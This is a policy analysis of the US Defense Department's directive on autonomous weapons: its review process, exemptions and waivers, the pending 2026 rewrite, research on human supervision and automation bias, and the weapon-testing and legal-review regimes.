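| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone watches for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it |
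| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training and controls they can understand |
| AI ethics rules | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The three officials can accept plans before development, but they need evidence before fielding. The exceptions are the limits on time and area and the risk to bystanders, which are separate checks only in the first review. The general rules on time and area still apply when the weapon reaches the troops, and the lawyers must consider civilians. But a drone can change a great deal during years of development, and the officials don't have to confirm before fielding that the design still meets these two requirements. A revised policy could easily add both checks to the second review.

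The checks contain no figures for acceptable error. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly rejects the lowest possible level as the standard, because a weapon could reach that only by never attacking. A commander might reasonably accept more errors from a weapon that is an aircraft carrier's last defence than from a drone that hunts supply lorries. Without published figures, one of two similar drones could be approved and the other rejected, depending on who holds the three posts.

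The timing of the reviews also leaves gaps. A service can build a prototype autonomous weapon and take it on exercise before any senior official has reviewed it, because the reviews are required only before formal development and before fielding. Formal development begins at a decision called Milestone B for the largest programmes. For others it begins after a preliminary design review, when engineers have finished the early technology work. Fielding means operational use, so it excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

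A finished drone that a company developed with its own money would apparently need only the fielding review if the Pentagon bought it. The three officials would then first see the design when changing it is slow and expensive. They could still refuse it. But Replicator's managers chose existing drones because they were in a hurry, and officials under the same time pressure would find it hard to send a drone back for a new sensor.

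### The working group and the waiver

A working group prepares the reviews because the under secretaries and the vice chairman have little time to study recognition software. Its members come from the three under secretaries' offices, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and four parts of the Joint Staff. The group advises the three reviewing officials but doesn't vote. When a service asks, the group also tells it whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise.

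The 2023 rewrite added the working group and a one-page flowchart, and lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense at the time that the additions were helpful. But the group waits for questions, so if a service wrongly decides that its drone is exempt, the group may never hear of it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must require programmes to record why a weapon is exempt, but the directive doesn't require anyone outside the programme to check the reasoning.

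In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who sign reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive senior review. The directive's design rules, tests and requirement for the service's own legal review still apply. But the department doesn't define "urgent" or put an expiry date on waivers. In a war in which jamming was defeating thousands of drones a week, almost any request for a drone that needs no radio link would be urgent, and a waiver granted in the first month could last until the war ended.

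### Two weapons on the flowchart

Suppose the Navy wants a new version of the close-in gun for a crewed destroyer. The gun has an automatic mode, so the Navy can't treat it as semi-autonomous. But a sailor can stop it, it fires only at incoming missiles and drones, and it protects a ship with people on board from attacks that arrive in seconds. Under the flowchart, the gun is therefore exempt from senior review and goes through the ordinary process of purchasing, testing and legal checks. If the Navy later wanted the gun to pick out and destroy radars on a hostile coast by itself, the exemption would not apply, because the gun would no longer be intercepting an attack.

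The Army's drone from the first example, which searches for air-defence vehicles behind the front, does not qualify for any exemption. No operator selects the vehicle, so the drone is not semi-autonomous. Nobody supervises it after jamming cuts the link, and it attacks instead of defending, so neither defensive exemption applies. Its warhead rules out the non-lethal exemption. The Army must therefore send a request to the under secretary for policy before formal development.

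The reviewers would want to know how the drone recognises the edge of its search area without a satellite signal, and what it does if its battery runs low before it finds a target. The Army might answer that the drone compares camera images with a stored map, and that it disarms itself and lands after 20 minutes. A written answer is enough at that stage, but before fielding the drone the Army has to show results from tests that include jammers and decoys. If any of the three officials refuses, the flowchart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the weapon.

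The approval applies only while the drone and its use stay close to what the officials reviewed. If the Army later adds fuel lorries to the target list, the drone needs both reviews again, because its targets differ substantially from the approved ones. It also needs both again if a substantial change to its algorithms, mission, operating environment or expected countermeasures takes it outside the original approval.

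The word "substantially" is difficult to apply to software that engineers retrain every few weeks. Reviews would take up nearly all of the officials' time if every retraining counted as a substantial change, but if none did, the drone could gradually become a different weapon from the one they approved. The Army could reduce the problem by agreeing on measurable limits in the first review. For example, a new version could need fresh approval if it mistakes civilian lorries for targets more often than the old one.

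### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack, though people often describe it as doing one or the other. It does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Even a drone that picks out individual soldiers could go to the three officials for approval, although it would have to pass the legal review.

According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. The text supports only the weaker conclusion that such a weapon needs approval or a waiver. Just Security found no reports that the Pentagon has deployed one, but also no direct statement that it hasn't. Some projects could eventually produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

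Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty on these weapons, has criticised the directive as a poor substitute for law. The directive is internal policy, it doesn't bind agencies outside the Pentagon, and officials can waive the review when the pressure to use an untested weapon is greatest. The group also considers "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak a standard because it sets no minimum level of human control.

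Scharre, the lead drafter of the 2012 version of the directive, has defended it as a procedure for deciding hard cases rather than a judgment on weapons not yet designed. The Pentagon took a similar position in 2023, when a spokesperson said the directive was meant to ensure that the department could develop and field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needed them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

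This is a fairly good answer to the complaint that the standard is vague, because requiring a person to approve each shot would prevent the use of the guns that protect sailors from missiles. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the directive is only policy. People outside the Pentagon can't yet tell whether officials follow the procedure, so it can't reassure them.

### What is known about actual reviews

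The Pentagon has not published a list of weapons that have gone through senior review, or a count of approvals, refusals or waivers. When DefenseScoop asked in September 2023, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

Secrecy about individual weapons is defensible. If an enemy learned that the officials had approved a drone that needs no radio link to find a certain type of radar, it would know what to change. The case for keeping yearly totals secret is much weaker. An enemy would learn almost nothing about any weapon from the number of requests, approvals, refusals and waivers, but publishing those figures would show whether the officials ever refuse.

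No approvals are known, perhaps because the services have few autonomous attack weapons ready for review. Or they may have many capable ones and keep them out of senior review by calling them semi-autonomous, which the directive makes easy.

### Weapons that could act alone

The department defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review. But if a drone can find and attack targets by itself, its programme office can declare that nobody intends to use it that way and argue that it has no autonomous mode. The difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be small, as with Anduril's Altius drones, described earlier.

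Under the directive, commanders may not use such a drone autonomously without specific approval. This safeguard is an order, and a commander can change or break an order much faster than engineers can remove the software. A unit losing most of its drones to jamming has a strong reason to switch on a function that would let the drones finish their attacks.

The Pentagon could instead require senior review for every weapon that is technically able to select targets. That would close the gap but probably overwhelm the reviewers, because cheap recognition software can now turn almost any camera drone into such a weapon. A better test is how hard it would be to enable target selection. If a soldier can do it from a menu, or the manufacturer by remote update, the weapon should go to senior review. If it would take a new program and new tests, the exemption is reasonable. The working group could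 apply this test if every programme had to list its weapon's unused functions.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, to keep up with changes in AI. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's wider policy on military AI, which includes new requirements for suppliers' contracts.

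That policy could lead to a looser directive or a stricter one. Agencies are to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a drafter could treat one of the two senior reviews as such a barrier. But the White House also wants all military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link in the middle of an attack. A strict reading of the definition would therefore require more than the 2023 directive, which accepts a weapon that breaks off its own attack. The drafters could avoid this stricter requirement by counting a software correction between missions as corrective action.

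The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and "operational authorities", but it doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander's order to launch would satisfy the memorandum's wording even if nobody understood what the weapon might attack, so it matters a lot whether the drafters also keep the older phrase.

Annual reviews would be a large change for a policy that went a decade before its last full rewrite. They would let the department correct mistakes sooner and deal with new kinds of software. But if three years pass between a drone's two approvals, the drone could start under one version of the rules and finish three versions later. Its engineers would need to know which version applies. The Pentagon could let a programme keep the rules it started under, except for changes that concern safety.

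The Pentagon had not published a revision by 8 December. It may be late, or it may have finished a text and kept it internal, although it cleared the 2023 directive for public release. The White House separately ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within the same 90 days, which could contain some of the rules on autonomous weapons. Until the Pentagon announces a replacement, programme managers outside any secret process have only the 2023 text to follow.

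### Proposals for the new version

Just Security argues that the directive should be updated rather than overhauled. It calls for a clearer definition of a target group and for the Pentagon to decide how the categories apply to what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and offer commanders courses of action. A drone that only attacks targets from a list is semi-autonomous if an officer wrote the list. Its category is much less clear if one AI system wrote the list, another assigned the drones and an officer approved the whole plan in 20 seconds.

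CSIS has proposed extending the directive to the software that helps choose targets. The war in Iran provides an argument for doing so. Just Security points out that AI there has already automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon fires. A mistake in targeting software can affect more weapons than a mistake in one drone, since a single faulty target list may direct aircraft, artillery and missiles.

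The main difficulty is deciding which software needs senior review. Armies use software to translate intercepted messages, sort photographs and predict the weather, and all of it affects which targets they attack. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could not review every program and update. The department could apply the directive's general rules on testing and clear controls to any program that nominates or ranks targets, and reserve senior review for the riskiest programs, whose output goes to weapons without a separate check by a person.

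### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported the letter, in which Gallego (2026) asked for answers to six questions by 26 June:

- how the new directive will prevent attacks on American troops by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or because of bad recommendations from targeting software
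- whether the Pentagon has assessed the risk that enemies will exploit such incidents to get American forces expelled from allied territory
- how it balances fast adoption against the risk that enemies will manipulate the weapons
- what protects civilians in countries that host American forces
- whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often
- which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has any of its own.

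The second and third questions concern a danger that an ordinary test could miss. An enemy could exploit a weakness in an American drone by imitating a target's signal and luring the drone into a village in an allied country. The host government might then close its bases or its airspace to American forces. Gallego argues that fielding weapons in a hurry would make this trick more tempting.

The 2023 directive requires reviewers to consider interference by outsiders and the risk to people who are not targets, including friendly troops. It does not require them to consider what a host government knows or has agreed to. A revised directive could add that check before the Pentagon stations an autonomous weapon in an allied country. Briefing the host government would take little effort and could help the Pentagon avoid losing an air base.

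### What Congress has required

Congress has so far left the content of the directive to the Pentagon and asked mainly for information. The 2024 defence act requires the secretary of defence to notify the armed services committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers.

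Because of these reporting duties, some members of Congress should know more than the public does, including whether Hegseth has already changed the directive. The duties also give lawmakers a chance to object or withhold money. But a notice that arrives after a waiver can't prevent the first use of the weapon, and a yearly report may arrive many months after an approval. The reports go to committees, not the public, so the public can't learn from them whether the officials ever refuse a weapon.

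In 2026 lawmakers tried to put rules on human judgment into law, after the Pentagon moved against the AI company Anthropic. The company had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the dispute. On 8 June Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

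The annual defence bill had a better chance of passing. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate committee's version to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, describes a requirement for rules on testing, verification and human oversight before the Pentagon prototypes, formally develops or fields weapons with autonomy and AI. The mention of prototypes matters because the directive's first review comes only after the early technology work. The House also included human-judgment rules in the version it passed in July.

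The Senate Armed Services Committee didn't say whether the human-judgment rules had survived when it announced the negotiated text on 8 December. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text, no section heading in the parts on procurement and research mentions human judgment. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the rules, because they could be in a later part, which is where Congress put the 2025 reporting duty in that year's act. The bill was not yet law on 8 December, so "appropriate levels of human judgment" was still only a Pentagon policy.

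Putting the standard in a statute would mainly protect it from change. Under the order for annual reviews, a secretary could weaken the directive every year, but could not change a law. Copying the directive's phrase into law would not make it more precise, though. Lawmakers would get more from requiring specific duties, such as a recorded limit on how long and where each autonomous weapon may operate, than from a general promise that people remain responsible.

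### What the portfolio manager changes

The under secretary for policy, who oversees the directive, must now consult the unmanned systems portfolio manager on drone matters. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) notes that the portfolio covers both offensive and defensive systems. It therefore includes the interceptors that usually skip senior review and the attack drones most likely to need it.

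The manager is consulted on the rewrite but does not approve any weapon. Consultation is useful because the manager will know which checks delay programmes for no good reason and which faults keep appearing in tests. The manager can also halt the fielding of a dangerous drone, even one exempt from senior review. But the Pentagon will judge the manager largely by how many drones reach the troops, which gives the manager a reason to ask for wider exemptions.

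The manager's other powers may affect senior review more than the right to be consulted does. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment is one of three officials who must sign before a weapon is fielded, but Hegseth has told the under secretary to support the manager, which could make it awkward to veto a drone the manager wants to deliver. The manager also reports directly to the deputy secretary, who decides on waivers. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs depend less on the drone programme, so they have more responsibility for refusing a bad weapon.

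The 2023 directive makes the service secretaries responsible for submitting weapons for review, because the services ran most drone programmes when it was written. The manager now decides when many of those programmes enter formal development. If it is unclear whether the service or the manager must request a review, each could assume the other has done so. The new version of the directive could require the manager to submit every autonomous weapon in the portfolio, and give the working group, where the manager has no seat, the final decision on which ones are exempt.

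## Whether human operators can supervise autonomous weapons

The Pentagon exempts some defensive weapons from senior review partly because an operator can watch and stop them. Such supervision protects people only if the operator can catch a mistake in time. Experiments suggest that one person can direct a large group of robots, but there is much less evidence that they can properly judge every attack the group might make.

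### What a supervisor has to do

Before an operator-supervised weapon strikes, its operator must notice that it is about to attack, understand what it is attacking, decide whether the attack is right and, if not, stop it. Suppose one of the radar-hunting munitions from the ambulance example shows its operator a target 20 seconds before impact. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to study the camera picture, 4 to decide and 2 to send the order to abort. That leaves 2 seconds, so an operator who first spends 5 seconds looking at another munition will be too late to stop the strike.

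Operators often fail at the first two steps because they have lost situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Operators can lose it when they have too much to do, but also when they have too little, because boredom makes them complacent, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008) explain in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

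Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, affects the decision itself. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which the operator follows the machine's wrong advice.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. Teaching operators to distrust their machines would therefore not solve the problem.

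### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines that one operator can handle with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich set out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*:

*machines per operator* = *neglect time* / *interaction time* + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. If each drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise 60/10 + 1, or 7, drones. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to the other six.

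An operator with seven such drones is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five 71%, so four is a more realistic limit.

As groups of drones grow, one operator soon cannot handle each drone individually. If each of 50 drones needs 10 seconds of attention every minute, the group needs 500 seconds per minute, enough to fully occupy more than eight people. For one person to manage all 50, software would have to cut the attention each drone needs to 1.2 seconds a minute.

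The formula also leaves out several things that lower the limit. Olsen and Goodrich warned that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. Cummings and Mitchell added the time drones spend waiting for an operator who is busy or has not noticed a problem.

One experiment tested 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, using one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. When drones had to wait for an operator, it was mostly because the operator had not realised that a drone needed them. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

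Including the waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% at the highest level of automation and by up to 67% at other levels. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Unexpectedly, users of a version that recommended changes to the drones' schedule became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

Averages also hide the moments when several machines need attention at once. Suppose 20 munitions each find one target at a random time during a 30-minute search, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check each target. The operator would be busy for only five minutes in total, and the formula would allow 120 munitions. But the chance that at least two targets appear within 15 seconds of each other is

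1 − (1 − 19 × 15 / 1,800)^20 ≈ 97%.

With five munitions, the chance falls to about 16%. Real attacks would probably produce more clashes, because several radars may switch on in response to the same aircraft. If each munition waits for approval, a clash only delays the attack, although the radar may escape. If each munition attacks unless an operator stops it, the operator may not check the second target.

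The formula's most serious omission is the quality of the operator's judgment. If an operator approves every target after one second and the neglect time is 60 seconds, the formula gives a capacity of 61 drones, even if every approval is wrong.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which older versions of the formula were too optimistic. Its model predicted better by separating what a robot can do alone from how a person chooses to divide attention. Giving orders to groups of robots raised the number that one person could manage, but the operator could see less of each robot and had less control over it. That loss may not matter much in a search, but it matters a great deal with weapons, because one munition can hit an ambulance while the rest of the group does what its commander wants.

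### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known failures of supervision involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can detect, classify and engage targets largely by itself. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both of the jet's crew members died, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile attacking the battery's radar. The battery's operators had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

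British investigators blamed the failure of the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly and the Patriot's overly wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2004). FlightGlobal (2004) reported that they also blamed the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. A pilots' forum thread, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, reproduces their finding that crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The investigators thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

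A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F-18 during the invasion, according to the Center for a New American Security (2017), and the two incidents killed three people. Breaking Defense counted 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

In 2004 the Army Research Laboratory reviewed the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of air-defence artillery, who was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

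In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on the people who bought and built the software. Ding argues that Army users and software contractors had too little contact during the Patriot's development, and that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the computer malfunction. Both explanations can be right, because poor software produced the false alarm and poor training made the crew less likely to question it.

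The Tornado case is also weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because the battery's crew were largely following Army training that had taught them to trust the system and fire early. A more sceptical operator might have saved the jet, but so might an order to wait a few more seconds when the only apparent threat was to the battery. Waiting would also have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the battery's crew.

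### Experiments with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied trust in machines among 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

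People who knew almost nothing about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators rely on AI more. These figures do not measure mistakes, because they include changes made after correct advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9% of the time, counting rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3%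 for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how much the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, but in only 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers almost equally often in both cases.

These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets knew more about AI, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Nobody in the experiment was tired or under attack. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, which may be more common when a person watches a weapon that rarely needs intervention. Even the cadets accepted about one in twelve wrong recommendations when they had enough information to reject them.

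The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

### One commander and more than 100 robots

The strongest evidence that one person can direct a very large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the research agency DARPA. In its final field exercise, one "swarm commander" directed more than 100 ground and air robots at an Army site built for urban training. The commander's workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but they still completed the missions (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*).

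In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that the commander used a virtual-reality display to choose preset "plays", each of which could give tasks to many robots at once. Drones with low batteries automatically summoned replacements. Adams asked for workload ratings every 10 minutes and measured workload with body sensors. Periods of overload, such as when wind reached 29 miles an hour, typically lasted three to five minutes. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a second OFFSET team used a field experiment to examine whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

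The exercises show that the fan-out limit applies to machines that each need individual attention. A commander can exceed it by giving orders to groups and letting the robots solve routine problems. But the Adams study measured workload and completed missions, not how often the commander would have caught a robot about to attack the wrong person. The swarm commander was also part of the team that built the system, and other team members handled the batteries and equipment.

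More recent experiments test parts of the supervisor's job. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to report its colour. Adding or removing two to four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more. After a small reduction, the volunteers' workload stayed higher than the new number of drones alone would explain.

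This suggests that operators are most likely to miss something just after a large group of drones joins them. However, the test measured only watching, and software could often report a missing drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues note that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

*FleetScape* (2026) gives a better idea of how long such problems take to handle. It describes a planned study in which pilots would supervise 5, 10 or 15 inspection drones. In preliminary trials, pilots needed about 38 seconds to take manual control after a collision warning or the loss of satellite navigation, including 5 seconds to understand the situation. That may be acceptable for inspecting a building, but it is almost twice as long as the operator in the earlier example had to stop a munition.

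### Reports of 20-second checks in Israel

The Israeli military has used decision-support systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The journalists reported that officers often checked mainly that the target was a man.

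The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also consider the early accounts of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They think the results depended more on how much certainty commanders required.

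The interviews are evidence of how some officers worked during part of the war, but six people's accounts can't establish how long a typical check took across the military, or how many people died because of mistaken recommendations. The military's denial describes what analysts were supposed to do, which doesn't show what they did when commanders wanted more targets.

The length of a check is also an incomplete measure of its quality. Twenty seconds can be enough to confirm that a clear picture shows a tank, but not to review the evidence that a particular man belongs to an armed group, unless another analyst has already done so. Software records could settle much of the dispute by showing which evidence each analyst opened, for how long, and how often the analyst rejected a recommendation. If tests showed that one recommendation in ten was wrong but analysts rejected almost none, the human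 check would not be working.

### Remedies and the effect of jamming

Ministries can make supervision easier in five main ways. Researchers have tried some of them with human operators, mostly students, volunteers or development teams rather than troops in combat.

| Remedy | Evidence from operators | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | None of these experiments tested them | Time limits still work, but area limits need navigation that doesn't depend on satellites |
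| Fewer machines per person | Volunteers became less accurate after large increases in number | Helps only while the operator has a link |
| Better displays | 12 people compared four levels of decision support; OFFSET used virtual reality in the field | The display may go blank or show old information |
| Training | Cadets made fewer errors than the public, but training may not be the reason | Still helps people decide whether to launch |
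| Abort function | Operators used a 30-second veto in a simulation | Fails unless the weapon breaks off by itself |

Limits on area, time and target type have the least support from operator experiments, but they are the most useful when the link to the operator fails, because they still apply. They also reduce what the operator has to judge during the attack. Limits on target type still depend on the recognition software, as the ambulance example showed.

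Attempts to improve displays have had mixed results. Adams credits clear icons and the removal of unnecessary detail with helping the swarm commander, but the schedule recommendations in the 2008 experiment made supervision worse. Even highly trained pilots can develop automation bias because of how a system presents information, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. A ministry should therefore ask operators whether a display is easy to use, and also test it by planting wrong targets and counting how many the operators catch.

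Jamming makes it hard to design an abort function. If a weapon attacks unless it is ordered to stop, an enemy can remove the human check by jamming the link, but if the weapon needs permission to attack, the same jamming protects the target. Armies want autonomous weapons largely to keep jamming from stopping an attack, so they will be reluctant to accept a weapon that breaks off whenever it loses contact.

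Links that resist jamming would help operators supervise the weapons, but they may take years to prove. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) proposes pilot projects for such links in 2026 and 2027, followed by trials of people and machines together under realistic conditions in 2029 and 2030.

Jamming is largely not a problem for a warship's close-in gun, because its operator is on the same ship and can stop it through a cable. A drone far behind enemy lines depends on a wireless link that can be jammed. Reviewers should treat the drone as supervised only for the part of its mission in which that link has survived realistic jamming tests. For the rest of the mission, they should judge it as a weapon that nobody can stop.

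## Who tests the weapons and reviews their legality

Before troops receive an autonomous weapon, testers, safety engineers and lawyers each examine it. They protect people only if they can tell the officials who want the weapon that it isn't ready. In June 2026 Hegseth gave much of this checking to the portfolio manager's office, whose main job is to deliver drones quickly.

### What each check needs

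To test the Army's drone that searches for air-defence vehicles behind the front, operational testers need jammers, decoys and many flights over varied ground, with civilian lorries in the area and crews who did not help to design the drone. A manufacturer's demonstration is a poor substitute because the manufacturer picks the weather, the ground and the crew.

Safety engineers assess the risk of accidents, including those that could hurt the drone's crew. They list the hazards, such as a warhead that arms in the launcher or a drone that leaves its search area, and estimate how severe and likely each is. They then change the design, or a suitably senior official accepts the remaining risk. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires the most thorough analysis when software controls something dangerous and nobody can intervene.

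In a legal weapon review, lawyers decide whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. They check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. A rifle doesn't choose targets, so lawyers can judge it largely from its ammunition. For an autonomous drone, they also need test figures on how often it mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, and over what kind of ground, so poor testing weakens the legal review.

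| Check | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | The services' test agencies, with an independent director overseeing selected programmes | The services' trials units and the purchasing organisation |
| Safety certification | The services' safety boards, using the portfolio manager's standards for drones in the portfolio | Named senior officers, under the Military Aviation Authority's rules for aircraft |
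| Legal weapon review | Lawyers in each service and the department's general counsel | A joint team of lawyers from the three services |

The main American test agencies include the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Air Force Test Center, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Air Force officials working on the T-7A, a new training jet, had trouble getting data on time and transferring large files. Testers of autonomous drones will need even more data if they want to see what the software detected before each attack.

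### Why software updates strain all three

Suppose testers want to be 95% sure that the drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1% of its attacks. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5% for a drone with a 1% error rate:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 299.

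To show with 95% confidence that a drone errs in fewer than one in 100 attacks, testers need 473 trials if it makes one mistake. To show that it errs in fewer than one in 1,000, they need 2,995 trials without a mistake.

These results apply to one version of the software. If engineers retrain the recognition program every two weeks and the testers start again each time, the 1% limit alone requires 26 × 299, or 7,774, faultless trials a year. Testers can run most of them on recorded video or in a simulator and fly the rest. But a simulator contains only the vehicles and camouflage that its programmers thought of, so the flights have to include things they did not expect.

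Retraining also creates a problem for safety engineers, who certify a particular version of the software. With ordinary software, they can see which lines have changed and test the functions that depend on them. Retraining changes many of a neural network's internal numbers at once, and a drone that becomes better at recognising launchers in snow may become worse at it in towns. One remedy is to put the search boundary, the time limit and the command to disarm in a separate, simple program that retraining doesn't touch. Engineers can then keep their certification of those limits, but they still have to test the recognition software.

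Lawyers have to decide when an update has produced a new weapon. Measurable limits could help both them and the officials who conduct senior reviews. They would not help with a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because it has no fixed version to test.

The Pentagon's testing policies are poorly suited to frequent updates. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) called for testers to join programmes early and test repeatedly. It also recommended digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon that engineers keep up to date. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not addressed any of them, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

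### How states carry out legal reviews

More than 170 states belong to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires legal reviews of weapons. Only about 20 states are publicly known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. Others may review weapons privately, since the treaty doesn't require them to publish anything. The duty also covers weapons that a state buys abroad, and an importer may have little information beyond the seller's marketing material.

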